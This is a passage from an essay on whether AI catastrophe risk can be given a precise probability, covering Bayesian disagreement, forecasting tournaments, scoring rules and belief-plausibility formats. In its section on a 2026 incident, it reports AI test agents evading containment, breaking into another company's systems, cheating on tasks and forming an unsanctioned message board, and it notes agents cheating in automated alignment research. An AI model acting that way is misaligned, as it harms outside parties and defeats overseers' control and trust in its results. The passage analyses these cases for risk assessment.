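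This is a good reason to state numbers in a discussion, but it doesn't help a minister defend a rule to people who reject the number behind it. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom. That principle provides no evidence that the risk is low, so someone who cannot justify an estimate of 10% still cannot justify one close to zero.

### When rival theories fit the same history

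Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is practical, and better evidence could answer it. A more far-reaching objection, published online in 2026, is that present evidence would not lead even ideal Bayesian reasoners with unlimited computing power to a single probability for an unprecedented catastrophe. On this account, a probability is canonical if every reasonable scientific framework gives roughly the same value from the available evidence. The probability of an AI catastrophe is not canonical in this sense, unlike that of a large asteroid impact.

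AI systems have improved quickly so far, and no catastrophe has occurred. This record fits two frameworks. In one, AI systems behave well while they are weak and turn against people once they are strong enough to succeed. In the other, companies, courts and regulators keep finding faults and correcting them. Another year of quick improvement without a catastrophe is about equally probable under both, so the likelihood ratio stays near 1 and people keep roughly the credences they started with.

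Suppose a pessimist's credence that alignment fails is 0.9 and an optimist's is 0.1, so their odds of failure are 9 to 1 and 1 to 9. The table shows how likely each thinks failure is after seeing different kinds of evidence.

| Likelihood ratio in favour of failure | Pessimist | Optimist |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence yet | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 1.2 for both | 0.92 | 0.12 |
| 100 for both | 0.999 | 0.92 |
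| 2 for the pessimist, 1/2 for the optimist | 0.95 | 0.05 |

With a ratio of 1.2, the two people remain almost as far apart as before, whereas with a ratio of 100, both think failure very likely and their starting points hardly matter. About 25 independent results with a ratio of 1.2 would have nearly the same effect as one with a ratio of 100, but 25 tests of similar models by similar methods are not independent.

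In the last row, the two learn of the same event and their estimates move further apart, though neither has broken any rule of probability. They disagree about how probable the event was if alignment is going to fail, which was part of their original disagreement.

The optimist and the pessimist may still disagree after many such events. The pessimist's odds start out 81 times the optimist's. Suppose each new event either multiplies that ratio by 4, as in the last row, or divides it by 4. The two will nearly agree once the events that narrow the gap outnumber those that widen it by three, which brings the ratio down to about 1.3. If 60% of events narrow the gap, this takes 15 events on average. If only 51% do, it takes 150, which is more major surprises than any government can wait for.

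The starting credences come from the frameworks themselves. The argument compares a framework to a programming language, in which some ideas are short to write and others are long. The ideal reasoner it considers gives more initial weight to theories with shorter descriptions, halving the weight for each extra bit. If catastrophe takes three bits fewer to describe than safety in one language and three bits more in the other, the initial odds of catastrophe to safety are 8 to 1 in the first and 1 to 8 in the second, which give credences in catastrophe of about 0.89 and 0.11. The argument doesn't imply that the probability could be anything, because a program can translate one language into the other, and the difference in description lengths cannot exceed the length of that program.

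Many people define an existential catastrophe as the permanent loss of humanity's potential. No finite stretch of history can show that a loss is permanent, since a recovery might come later. People who turn this definition into something they can check will therefore draw the line in different places and give probabilities for different events. They can avoid this difficulty by asking instead about an event with a deadline, such as AI systems killing more than a billion people before 2100.

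### Does ordinary knowledge already bear on the question?

One critic of the argument imagined a planet that no meteor has ever hit, whose inhabitants see an object the size of the Moon heading towards them. They have no past cases, but they know physics, so it would be silly to call the probability of extinction unknowable. The critic said that people similarly know a great deal about algorithms, economics and geopolitics. In the critic's view, those who argue about AI risk routinely use such knowledge to question each other's assumptions, and a perfectly patient reasoner could find the source of their disagreement.

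In the meteor example, the inhabitants know the mechanism and are unsure only of the details, whereas people who disagree about AI disagree about the mechanism. More data will not help resolve that disagreement unless the data are more probable under one account than under the other, and unlimited computing power cannot create data of that kind. Even with a perfect simulation of the future, people would still have to decide which outcomes count as a catastrophe.

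A large amount of evidence can fail to discriminate between two theories, but we have to check case by case whether it does so here, and the argument rests mostly on the assumption that it does. The two frameworks fit the record partly because people have adjusted them to fit it. Some alignment researchers say that pessimists before 2020 expected advanced AI to pursue its goals with ruthless single-mindedness, and that language models have turned out to behave more like a multitude of humans. If that is a fair account of what pessimists expected, the likelihood ratio for this observation was not close to 1. Pessimists can answer that training AI systems to get results on long tasks will bring the ruthlessness back, which is a prediction people can test.

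Under the remedy proposed with this argument, people with rival frameworks would agree in advance on an event that would come before a catastrophe, and on whether it should raise or lower their estimate of the risk. For instance, if both sides agree that an AI system illegally acquiring $100 million of computing resources on its own would make catastrophe more likely, both will raise their estimates if it happens. Nobody made such an agreement before the two most relevant findings of 2026, and people have interpreted both findings in opposite ways.

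### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, which act by themselves over many steps, could find and exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to try to pass the tests without doing them as intended. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 700 agents joined the attack, mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The investigation did not check OpenAI's account.

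OpenAI traces the behaviour partly to its training, which rewards agents for completing tasks. Some agents earned that reward by cheating. One agent, which had to recreate a program without seeing it, found a way to reach the original and handed in an exact copy. OpenAI later reviewed the agents' written reasoning and found that cheating and unauthorised probing of nearby systems had become more common over training that contributed to the main model. Tasks that may have been impossible made the behaviour worse. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

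A pessimist would say that developers rewarded something other than what they wanted, and found out only after another company had been harmed. *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation* (2026) takes this view, and argues that better safeguards won't be enough as models improve and that nobody knows how to fix the training. A pessimist might therefore think that an incident like this was 60% likely by now if alignment is going to fail and 30% likely if it is going to succeed, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2.

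*What if We're Already "Solving" Alignment?* (Hanania, 2026) compares the tests to crashing cars without seatbelts or airbags and concluding that cars are inherently unsafe. The main model was a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, and it ran without the usual protections. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and software around its coding product could cut the tendency to compromise outside systems by more than 99%. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. An optimist might add that early, visible failures are typical of ordinary engineering, while in a world where alignment fails, the failures stay hidden. If the optimist gives the incident a probability of 30% in that world and 60% otherwise, the likelihood ratio is 1/2. These invented figures produce the last row of the table.

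Part of this conflict disappears once the pessimist and the optimist specify which claim their evidence bears on. The rise in cheating during training is evidence about alignment difficulty. Most of the evidence about safeguards concerns whether people can contain a system whose training went wrong, so it bears on the probability of catastrophe if alignment is hard. The earlier researcher, whose overall estimate of catastrophe was 9.8%, could accept the pessimist's ratio of 2 and raise her probability that alignment is hard from 60% to 75%. She could also accept some of the optimist's reassurance and lower her probability of catastrophe in that case from 15% to 12%. Her overall estimate would fall only to 9.5%, so anyone who saw only that figure would miss how much she had revised the other two.

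The optimist's evidence has some weaknesses. The figures on safeguards come from OpenAI, which ran the experiments after it knew what had gone wrong. Visible failures are also reassuring only if someone acts on them. Staff had seen agents using the unauthorised message board in May, yet in June the responders on duty decided not to stop a test in which agents had used it again. However, part of the improvement came from instructing the agents to stay within bounds. A system that obeys this instruction is doing what its developers intend, which is some evidence that alignment is easier than the break-in alone suggests.

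Weaker systems come before stronger ones, so people should expect the first incidents to be mild whether or not later ones are severe. The fact that the agents did little harm therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1, even if the break-in itself does not. Some commentators took comfort from the lack of harm. Scott Alexander, in *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* (2026), replies that the outermost cloud of a hurricane may bring only light rain, and nobody concludes from this that the hurricane will be mild.

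A person's sense of danger can also change for reasons that a likelihood ratio doesn't capture. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* (2026) describes how its writer had found the case for worrying about AI intellectually convincing since 2022, but it did not feel real until the break-in. That change may have come less from new evidence than from a decision to take old evidence seriously.

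### Automated alignment research

The other finding, which looks like good news, comes from the Anthropic study *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). The study gave AI agents the job of correcting ten known failures in other models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth) and giving in to jailbreaks (harmful requests disguised to get past a model's training).

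Five agents worked on each failure in parallel. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small model with it for about 30 minutes and received a score based on three to five public tests. It repeated this process for up to 48 hours. The score was a geometric mean, so a method that failed to improve the model on even one test scored zero. The agents never saw the test questions, and the researchers kept one further test entirely hidden from them. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

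For all ten failures, the top-scoring method improved the model on the hidden test. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 experienced researchers, who proposed ideas for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. They cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person. The comparison is biased toward the agents, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 noisy scores.

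In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated behavioural audit, close to the 72% scored by the released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training.

An optimist can say that a cheap automated search can fix known failures, and that a weaker system can already help align a stronger one. As people discover new failures, they can write tests for them and have AI agents search for fixes.

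A pessimist will point out that people had already identified and measured every failure on the list. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that without a test, the agents have nothing to improve against. They also did not check whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, the kind of training in which OpenAI's agents learned to cheat. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, describe a more general danger. Much alignment research involves vague questions whose answers are hard to check, so automated research could contain mistakes that neither people nor AI systems notice. Even if no AI system tried to sabotage the research, developers could then believe they had aligned the next system when they had not.

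Chen and colleagues confirmed that their agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported result. The researchers note, however, that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

How much this result should move a pessimist depends on why they are pessimistic. Someone who is 90% confident that alignment will fail because they expect the fatal failures to be hidden might have given the result a probability of 80% if alignment fails and 90% if it succeeds. Their confidence in failure then falls only to 89%. Someone equally confident because they thought even well-measured failures would resist training might have said 20% and 90%, and their confidence falls to 67%. A better test of both views would be to have one team plant a flaw in a model and another team, which doesn't know what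 the flaw is, try to find and remove it with automated help.

### Counting possible goals

Some pessimists think they can justify a high starting credence without waiting for any such test. They argue that only a tiny fraction of the goals an AI system could have would be good for people, so the system will almost certainly end up with other goals unless something points it firmly towards that fraction.

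But the size of the fraction depends on how one describes the goals, as with the sides and volumes of the factory's cubes. Suppose people would be safe only if a system cared about ten different things, such as honesty and human life. There are 1,024 combinations of these things it might care about, and only one is safe. If we instead count how many of the ten it cares about, there are 11 possibilities, and again only one is safe. If human writing presents these concerns as a package that a system learns either whole or not at all, there are just two possibilities. Spreading credence evenly over the possibilities gives a probability of safety of about 0.1%, 9% or 50%, respectively.

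A defender of the counting argument can reply that the first description is more natural than the last, which builds in a fact about human writing. Safe goals are rare under almost any description that leaves out such facts. This seems right, but training supplies the kind of information that the count leaves out. Perhaps very few of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as clever as a mouse would give it legs. Yet many animals that clever have legs, because evolution did not select sequences at random. Developers do not select AI systems at random either, and nobody yet knows how strongly their methods favour safe goals.

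Some people who accept the counting argument concede most of this. They may start with a chance of safety so small that it has thousands of zeros after the decimal point, then adjust for what a model learns from human text and later training, and arrive at something like 50%. Their estimate then depends almost entirely on their beliefs about training. The counting argument supports the claim that safety will not happen by accident, but we cannot use it to decide whether 10% is a better estimate than 30%.

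### Possibilities missing from the list

So far, we have assumed that both sides know all the rival explanations, but they may have missed some. Evidence can raise the probability of an explanation they consider unlikely, but if they have left an explanation out, evidence for it will raise the probability of one they included instead.

Suppose a researcher considers two accounts of how AI systems fail, and gives 70% to ordinary bugs and 30% to deliberate concealment. She then sees a test result that had a 2% probability under the first account and a 1% probability under the second. Her credence in ordinary bugs rises to 82%, even though that account made the result very unlikely. Now suppose she had also considered a third account, under which the result had a 90% probability. If she had initially given it only 1% and reduced the other two in proportion, it would have risen to about 35% and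 ordinary bugs would have fallen to 54%. Because she left out the third account, the result made her more confident in ordinary bugs when it should have made her less confident.

The obvious repair is to add "something else" to the list, perhaps at 10%, and reduce the other two to 63% and 27%. But then she has to say how probable the strange result is if the truth is something else, and she has no description of it to work from. If she says 90%, her credence in "something else" rises to about 85%, whereas if she says 0.1%, it drops to about 0.6%.

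A catch-all also makes it harder to use the probabilities in a decision. Suppose he thinks alignment has a 10% chance of failing if one of the accounts on his list is true, and that there is a 10% chance that none of them is. The listed accounts then contribute 9 percentage points to the probability of failure. "Something else" could contribute anything from 0 to 10, so the total lies between 9% and 19%. The threshold in the deployment example was about 17%, so his choice may depend on a possibility he cannot describe. He can get a single number, 14%, by assuming that failure is 50% likely under "something else", but nothing on his list supports that assumption.

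Narayanan and Kapoor quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who says that people must allow for errors in their own risk assessments, and that this allowance often dominates the estimate when a catastrophe is unlikely. Narayanan and Kapoor find this reasonable but conclude that the final number must then be a guess, because no model can calculate the probability that it is wrong.

People can still learn something about how often they overlook things. An engineer whose last ten projects all ran into unforeseen problems should expect another, even if she cannot say what it will be. Katie Steele and the philosopher Orri Stefánsson, who have studied how rational people should respond to new possibilities, accept that we can learn to recognise situations in which surprises are likely. AI development looks like one of these situations. For example, OpenAI had trained its agents to cooperate through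 an official tool but did not expect agents with separate tasks to find one another and build a message board.

Steele and Stefánsson also argue that rationality doesn't in general require a person to make room for a new possibility by shrinking her old credences in proportion, because a new idea can change how the old ones compare. If the researcher's new account deserves 20%, proportional shrinking turns her 70% and 30% into 56% and 24%, and ordinary bugs remain a little more than twice as likely as concealment. This is often sensible. But suppose she had never considered that a model might recognise when people are testing it. Once she does, good test results count for less against concealment, so the ratio between her two original credences should change.

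This makes precise credences harder to defend than thin evidence alone does. If new possibilities can rearrange the old probabilities in ways nobody can anticipate, he has no way to account for them in his 10% today. Anthony DiGiovanni concludes in *Should you go with your best guess?* that people who know their list of possibilities is incomplete should have imprecise credences.

If Carr is right, precise credences are still permissible, and he can treat the 14% as his honest opinion. But he should expect that new evidence could easily change it, and not always for the worse. His list of possibilities would also leave out good surprises, such as a cheap training method that nobody has proposed yet. The incomplete list is therefore a reason for her to widen her range at both ends, but on its own it doesn't give either of them a reason to think failure is more likely.

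## Does the forecasting record justify precise numbers for AI risk?

Someone who puts the risk of alignment failure at 10% may be unable to derive that number from past cases or a theory, but he can still point to people who forecast messy political events well. Researchers have scored hundreds of thousands of these forecasters' probabilities against what happened. He can argue that if precise numbers were informative for political events, a precise number for alignment failure deserves some trust too.

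### What rounding costs

In 1961, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed that a force of Cuban exiles had about a 30% chance of toppling Fidel Castro. Their report told President Kennedy only that the plan had "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean good odds. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) retell the story in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* and then test whether vague language loses anything besides clarity.

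The researchers used 888,328 forecasts from a tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored between 2011 and 2015. In the tournament, 1,832 volunteers gave percentages on 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. The researchers divided the scale from 0% to 100% into equal bins and replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its bin. Two bins correspond to phrases like "we judge that", three to low, moderate and high confidence, and seven to a standard list of expressions such as "very unlikely". With three bins, for example, 70% and 95% both become 83.3%.

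The table shows how much the rounding raised the average Brier penalty. Friedman and colleagues use a score that is half the version used earlier, so someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. Superforecasters are the 2% of participants who performed best in a given year.

| Forecasters | Penalty before rounding | Rise with seven bins | Rise with three bins | Rise with two bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
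| Everyone | 0.153 | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained people working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained groups | 0.136 | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

The superforecasters' losses look larger than they are because their penalties were often close to zero to begin with. If someone gives 2% to an event that does not happen, the penalty is 0.0004. Rounding the forecast to 25% raises it to 0.0625, which is over 150 times as much but still small. With seven bins, the median rise for superforecasters was 10.2%, though they still lost more from rounding than the other forecasters did.

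On average, superforecasters in the study could reliably sort their judgments into about 11 bins, each roughly nine percentage points wide. Bins that size are narrow enough to separate 10% from 20%, but they don't show that anyone can tell 10% from 12%. An hour of training in probability helped people make finer distinctions, as did working in a team. Education and skill with numbers made little difference once the researchers controlled for accuracy.

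Estimates of AI risk mostly fall in the lowest of the seven bins, 0% to 14%, where exact percentages were valuable from the best forecasters but of doubtful value from others. Rounding every forecast in that bin to 7% raised the penalty for forecasters as a whole by 3.4% on average, but slightly lowered the median penalty. Under the logarithmic score, another common measure, rounding improved both the average and the median. The likely reason is overconfidence, since rounding to 7% helps forecasters who say 1% too readily. For superforecasters, however, rounding did the most damage in the two outermost bins, where it raised the penalty by 85.8% on average.

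None of this directly counts against her range. Nobody in the tournament reported a range, and Friedman and colleagues consider the midpoint the proper way to handle uncertainty about a probability. She disputes that, and her "5% to 30%" is not a rough way of saying 17.5%. The study shows that people who have a considered number should not make it less precise before reporting it.

### A number, and how easily it would move

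On this basis, Gregory Lewis advises against making an estimate vaguer to avoid sounding too sure. Suppose someone's best guess is that the United Nations has a 12% chance of declaring a famine in South Sudan this year. Lewis thinks that saying "about 10%" or "pretty unlikely" instead discards information without telling the listener how unsure the speaker is. Rounding can also distort later calculations, because multiplying by 10% instead of 12% gives an answer that is a sixth too low.

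Lewis would rather the speaker said "12%, but with five more hours of work I'd expect to move by 6 points", or gave the 12% with a range for what a group of superforecasters would say. Both convey what he calls the resilience of an estimate, which is what differed among the tennis spectator's three matches. He accepts that rounding to the nearest 10% does no detectable harm to ordinary forecasters, but replies that a real loss can be too small to detect. He also thinks that rounding should never improve a forecast on average, though the results for very low and very high forecasts suggest that it sometimes does, when it happens to correct for overconfidence.

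Resilience can matter considerably to a decision. Suppose two ministers face the original deployment choice and both put the probability of failure at 10%, so that deploying now is worth 40. One expects a year of research to leave the figure between 9% and 11%, and so would gain nothing by waiting. The other thinks the research has a one in four chance of raising the figure to 30%, and will otherwise lower it to about 3%. This minister would hold the system back after the bad result, for a value of 0, and deploy after the good one, for a value of 80. Waiting is therefore worth 0.75 × 80 = 60, or 20 more than deploying now, if the delay itself causes no loss. Reporting either minister's estimate as "10%" or "about 10%" would leave out this difference.

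People can also check claims about resilience fairly soon. If a forecaster says that a month of reading would move their estimate by 5 points, they can do the reading and see whether it does. But a correct prediction would show only that they can predict their own opinions, which a stubborn person can do almost perfectly while being wrong about the world.

She may find the format useful when she has a number. To use it for alignment failure, she would have to give a central estimate and then a measure of its stability, but she has no central estimate.

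### From elections and wars to AI

Lewis also argues, more boldly, that because forecasters do better than chance on hard geopolitical questions, we have reason to think similar reasoning gives "better than nothing" guesses about which actions do the most good. He thinks the challenges seem similar in both cases.

DiGiovanni replies in *Should you go with your best guess?* that beating chance is the wrong comparison, because someone who declines to give a single number is not picking one at random. A better argument is that superforecasters would have lost information by using very wide probability ranges for geopolitical questions, and DiGiovanni is willing to grant this. Whether it supports precise numbers on other subjects depends on how far the forecasters' skill carries over. Nobody has direct evidence that superforecasters are well calibrated about the far future, meaning that events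 they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. DiGiovanni thinks that beliefs about how far the skill carries over should themselves be imprecise.

Intuition can also mislead people in some fields. DiGiovanni cites Tetlock's finding that random guessing beat undergraduates at forecasting, and studies of people who were overconfident about the stock market. Being forced to name a figure doesn't tell people whether a new field resembles the ones where their intuition works or the ones where it misleads them.

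His next point is that important decisions depend on many estimates, so moderate imprecision in each can add up. Suppose a plan works only if five things all go right, and someone gives each a probability of between 60% and 80%, assuming the earlier ones have gone right. The probability that the plan works could then be from 8% to 33%. A forecaster who gave each step a precise 70% would get 17%, but the true probability would be 8% if every estimate were 10 points too high, and 33% if every estimate were 10 points too low.

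DiGiovanni is right that the argument depends on how far forecasting skill carries over to AI, but this doesn't show that the skill fails to carry over. Someone who has forecast elections, wars and trade talks well has shown some general competence, and that should get some weight when the subject is AI. A tournament that began in 2022 offers some evidence of how much weight it deserves.

### The tournament of 2022

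The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants, some superforecasters and some experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics, answered up to 172 questions with short, medium and long horizons. Hadshar and the institute say the tournament had four stages and rewarded participants for persuading others as well as for accuracy.

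The AI experts' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and three quarters of them gave 1% or less. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group changed the other's estimates much in four months of discussion. Many of these estimates were therefore resilient in Lewis's sense, but they differed too much to all be close to the truth.

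The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so for the long-range questions they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts. The idea is that careful people will converge on the truth if they have no better way to guess what other careful people will say. In some tests, such as forecasting the effects of Covid-19 policies, reciprocal scoring worked as well as ordinary scoring. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* raises two doubts about using it here. The method assumes that more effort brings forecasters closer to the right answer, which is unlikely if there is little evidence to find. And now that the 2022 medians are public, people in a later tournament could score well by repeating them, so agreement might grow even if forecasters had learned nothing new.

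Narayanan and Kapoor also read participants' written explanations and found hardly any quantitative models behind the numbers. Some forecasters imagined an AI system that persuades the operators of critical systems to hand over control. Others imagined one that cools the planet because computers run faster in the cold, or one that looks for resources in space and leaves people alone. These scenarios are reasonable to consider, but it is hard to see how anyone could use them to arrive at 0.38% rather than 3%.

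Waiting until 2100 would not settle the matter either, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out. The experts' median forecast implies a 97% chance that AI will not have killed everyone by then, and the superforecasters' implies 99.62%. If AI has not, the likelihood ratio favoring the superforecasters' figure will be about 1.03, so someone who began with no preference between the two would end up 50.7% confident in the superforecasters'.

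### What the resolved questions showed

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups underestimated progress in AI, and that superforecasters underestimated it more. The table gives the average probability each group assigned to what happened. The first three rows cover tests of language models in mathematics, general knowledge and reading long texts.

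| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If these four events were independent, the results would have been about 65 times as probable under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But all four depended on the same rapid improvement in AI systems, so it is fairer to treat them as closer to one surprise, to which the experts had given about two and a half times the probability that the superforecasters had.

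The forecasters overestimated progress in some technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become much cheaper than it did, and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 30 times as much in 2024 as they did. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public.

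Individual forecasters, however, did not beat two very simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but even the median did not clearly beat the trend rule. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to use such forecasts for AI catastrophe, since a rule that predicts no change would be right about human extinction every year until extinction happened.

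The institute also checked whether the people who did best on the short-range questions shared a particular view of the long-range risks, which would have given everyone else a reason to move towards that view. The correlations were all close to zero. Perhaps 38 questions from several fields, some tied to the same trends, are too few to reveal a weak connection. For now, though, nobody can use these scores to choose between 3% and 0.38%. The surprises about AI progress do not resolve the disagreement either. They suggest that alignment researchers may have less time than people thought in 2022, which is a reason for some forecasters to raise their estimates, but they are weak evidence of how hard the problem is.

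Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had warned of this in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a few months before the tournament began. Forecasting tournaments work by giving people feedback on their accuracy. For existential risk, that feedback comes slowly, and good short-term proxies are hard to find.

### Can a track record test a small probability?

Suppose one forecaster puts the risk at 1% and another at one in a million, and the first has the better record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it would be a mistake to trust the first on the basis of that record, because forecasters can greatly exaggerate rare dangers with little effect on their scores.

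Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who predict separate sets of events. In each set, the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F knows every true probability and reports it. G knows them too but never reports less than 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. They say each forecaster must make about a hundred million forecasts before F has a 95% chance of scoring better with the logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score.

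The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. If an event has a true probability p below 1%, G expects to score worse than F by

p ln(p/0.01) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/0.99)

which averages about 0.0025 as p runs from 0 to 1%. Only one event in a hundred is this unlikely, so over all events G's disadvantage is about 0.000025 per forecast. Luck produces much larger differences. The variance of a single score is about 0.25, so the difference between two averages of N forecasts has a standard deviation of √(0.5/N). F has a 95% chance of being ahead when the expected gap is 1.645 times this, which gives an N of about 2 billion.

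Narayanan and Kapoor wanted only the order of magnitude and left out the constants, so their figure of a hundred million is, if anything, too low for the case they describe. But that case is unusual, because in a real tournament everyone answers the same questions, so luck on a question affects both forecasters almost equally. The figure is much lower if we compare F and G on the same events, and lower still if we ask only about unlikely ones.

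| Events | Forecasts needed, logarithmic score | Forecasts needed, Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Separate sets, probabilities from 0 to 1 | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
| The same events, probabilities from 0 to 1 | 110,000 | 80,000 |
| The same events, probabilities from 0 to 1% | 1,100 | 800 |

The last two rows are rough, because only about five of the unlikely events would happen. They still show that Narayanan and Kapoor go too far in calling this kind of exaggeration "simply empirically undetectable", since a determined organiser could collect a thousand questions about rare events. All the figures assume that the events are independent, that F is never wrong and that G has no other fault. Real forecasters make many kinds of mistakes, which would make this exaggeration harder to isolate.

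Ordinary tournaments contain far fewer than a thousand such questions, so the argument applies to current forecasting records. A forecaster who puts the risk of extinction from AI at 1% and one who puts it at 0.01% could both have excellent records, and we could learn almost nothing from those records about which of them is better at forecasting rare dangers.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that scoring rules heavily penalize underestimates. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty. They conclude that anyone unsure of a small probability will sensibly report the higher end of their range, which inflates estimates of AI risk. This part of their argument is less convincing. Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance of an event is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%. The forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the average,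 0.505%. That is about half the higher figure and 50 times the lower one, but it is also the correct probability for a single event, given what the forecaster believes. It is inflated only if the forecaster's true belief is taken to be something like the median of the possible values, as Narayanan and Kapoor prefer in a note.

### One case, not many

His 10% is large enough that the difficulty with rare events hardly affects it. If he gave 10% to each of 30 similar, independent events and none happened, people could fairly accuse him of exaggerating, because that result would have only about a 4% chance if he was right. But he cannot find 30 similar cases, or even a reference class to draw them from. People will build the first AI systems more capable than themselves only once, and nobody could score the forecast if this ended in extinction.

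A forecaster can get feedback on questions that resolve sooner. Narayanan and Kapoor favour forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, where a forecaster can build a meaningful track record. Even then, the wording matters. When they wrote in 2024, more than 1,300 people on the forecasting site Metaculus collectively put the chance of human-machine intelligence parity before 2040 at 96%. The question defined parity as performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, so Narayanan and Kapoor could agree with the forecast and still think it meant little for policy.

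More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. The Forecasting Research Institute hopes to learn from such results whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold distinctive views about longer-range risks.

Until then, he has good grounds for giving exact figures on questions that have a deadline and resemble many others. If someone asks whether AI agents will break into another company's systems next year, "35%" is more useful than "quite possibly", and the accuracy of many such answers will show how far to trust the next one. He has no such track record for estimates of alignment failure. He may be right to say 10%, but he can't use forecasting scores to find out, before he has to act, whether 20% would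 have been better.

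## How can AI risk be stated without a single probability?

One expert might tell a minister that the risk of alignment failure is 10%, and another that it lies between 5% and 30%. The minister can't learn from either answer how much evidence points towards failure, how much points away from it and how much is missing. Some people have proposed formats that include this information, and others think experts should report something other than a probability of catastrophe.

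### Belief, Plausibility and ignorance

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, makes the most detailed proposal. It begins with the example of a six-sided die. Someone has seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank, so 1/3 is a reasonable estimate of the chance of rolling a star. But anywhere from one to four of the six sides could have a star.

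Lohn calls 1/6 the Belief in a star and 4/6 its Plausibility. Belief here means the strength of the evidence for a claim, and Plausibility means 1 minus the strength of the evidence against it. The gap between them, 3/6 for the star, is ignorance. The terms come from a theory that the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s.

In Lohn's example, Mrs. Peacock, a witness who is 80% reliable, accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. The jury then has a Belief of 0.8 in his guilt. The other 20% is ignorance, because an unreliable accusation is no evidence that he is innocent. Ordinary probability would assign that 20% to his innocence. Shafer (1992) treats the partially reliable witness as one of the main models for the theory.

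For AI risk, Lohn suggests a triplet [C, N, I] whose values add up to 1. C is certainty that a catastrophe will happen, N is certainty that it will not, and I is ignorance. The die's triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Her range for alignment failure becomes [0.05, 0.70, 0.25], because her lowest credences were 5% for failure and 70% for success. At this stage, the triplet and the range contain the same information, but Lohn warns that Belief and Plausibility may no longer bound a probability once someone combines conflicting evidence.

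### Two groups 250 times apart

In the spring of 2023, 11 people sceptical about AI risk and 11 experts concerned about it spent eight weeks on the question together. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Lohn gives the probability of an existential catastrophe as 0.1% for the sceptics and 25% for the concerned experts, a 250-fold gap. The study's abstract, which Hadshar posted, gives 0.12% and 20%, a gap of about 170-fold.

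To get from a triplet to a probability, Lohn uses p = C/(C + N), which leaves ignorance out. This is how someone gets 1/3 for the die from its visible sides. The formula allows the two groups to have the same Belief in catastrophe:

| Group | Possible triplet | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] | 0.0005 | 0.5005 | 0.0005/0.5 = 0.001 |
| Concerned | [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] | 0.0005 | 0.9985 | 0.0005/0.002 = 0.25 |

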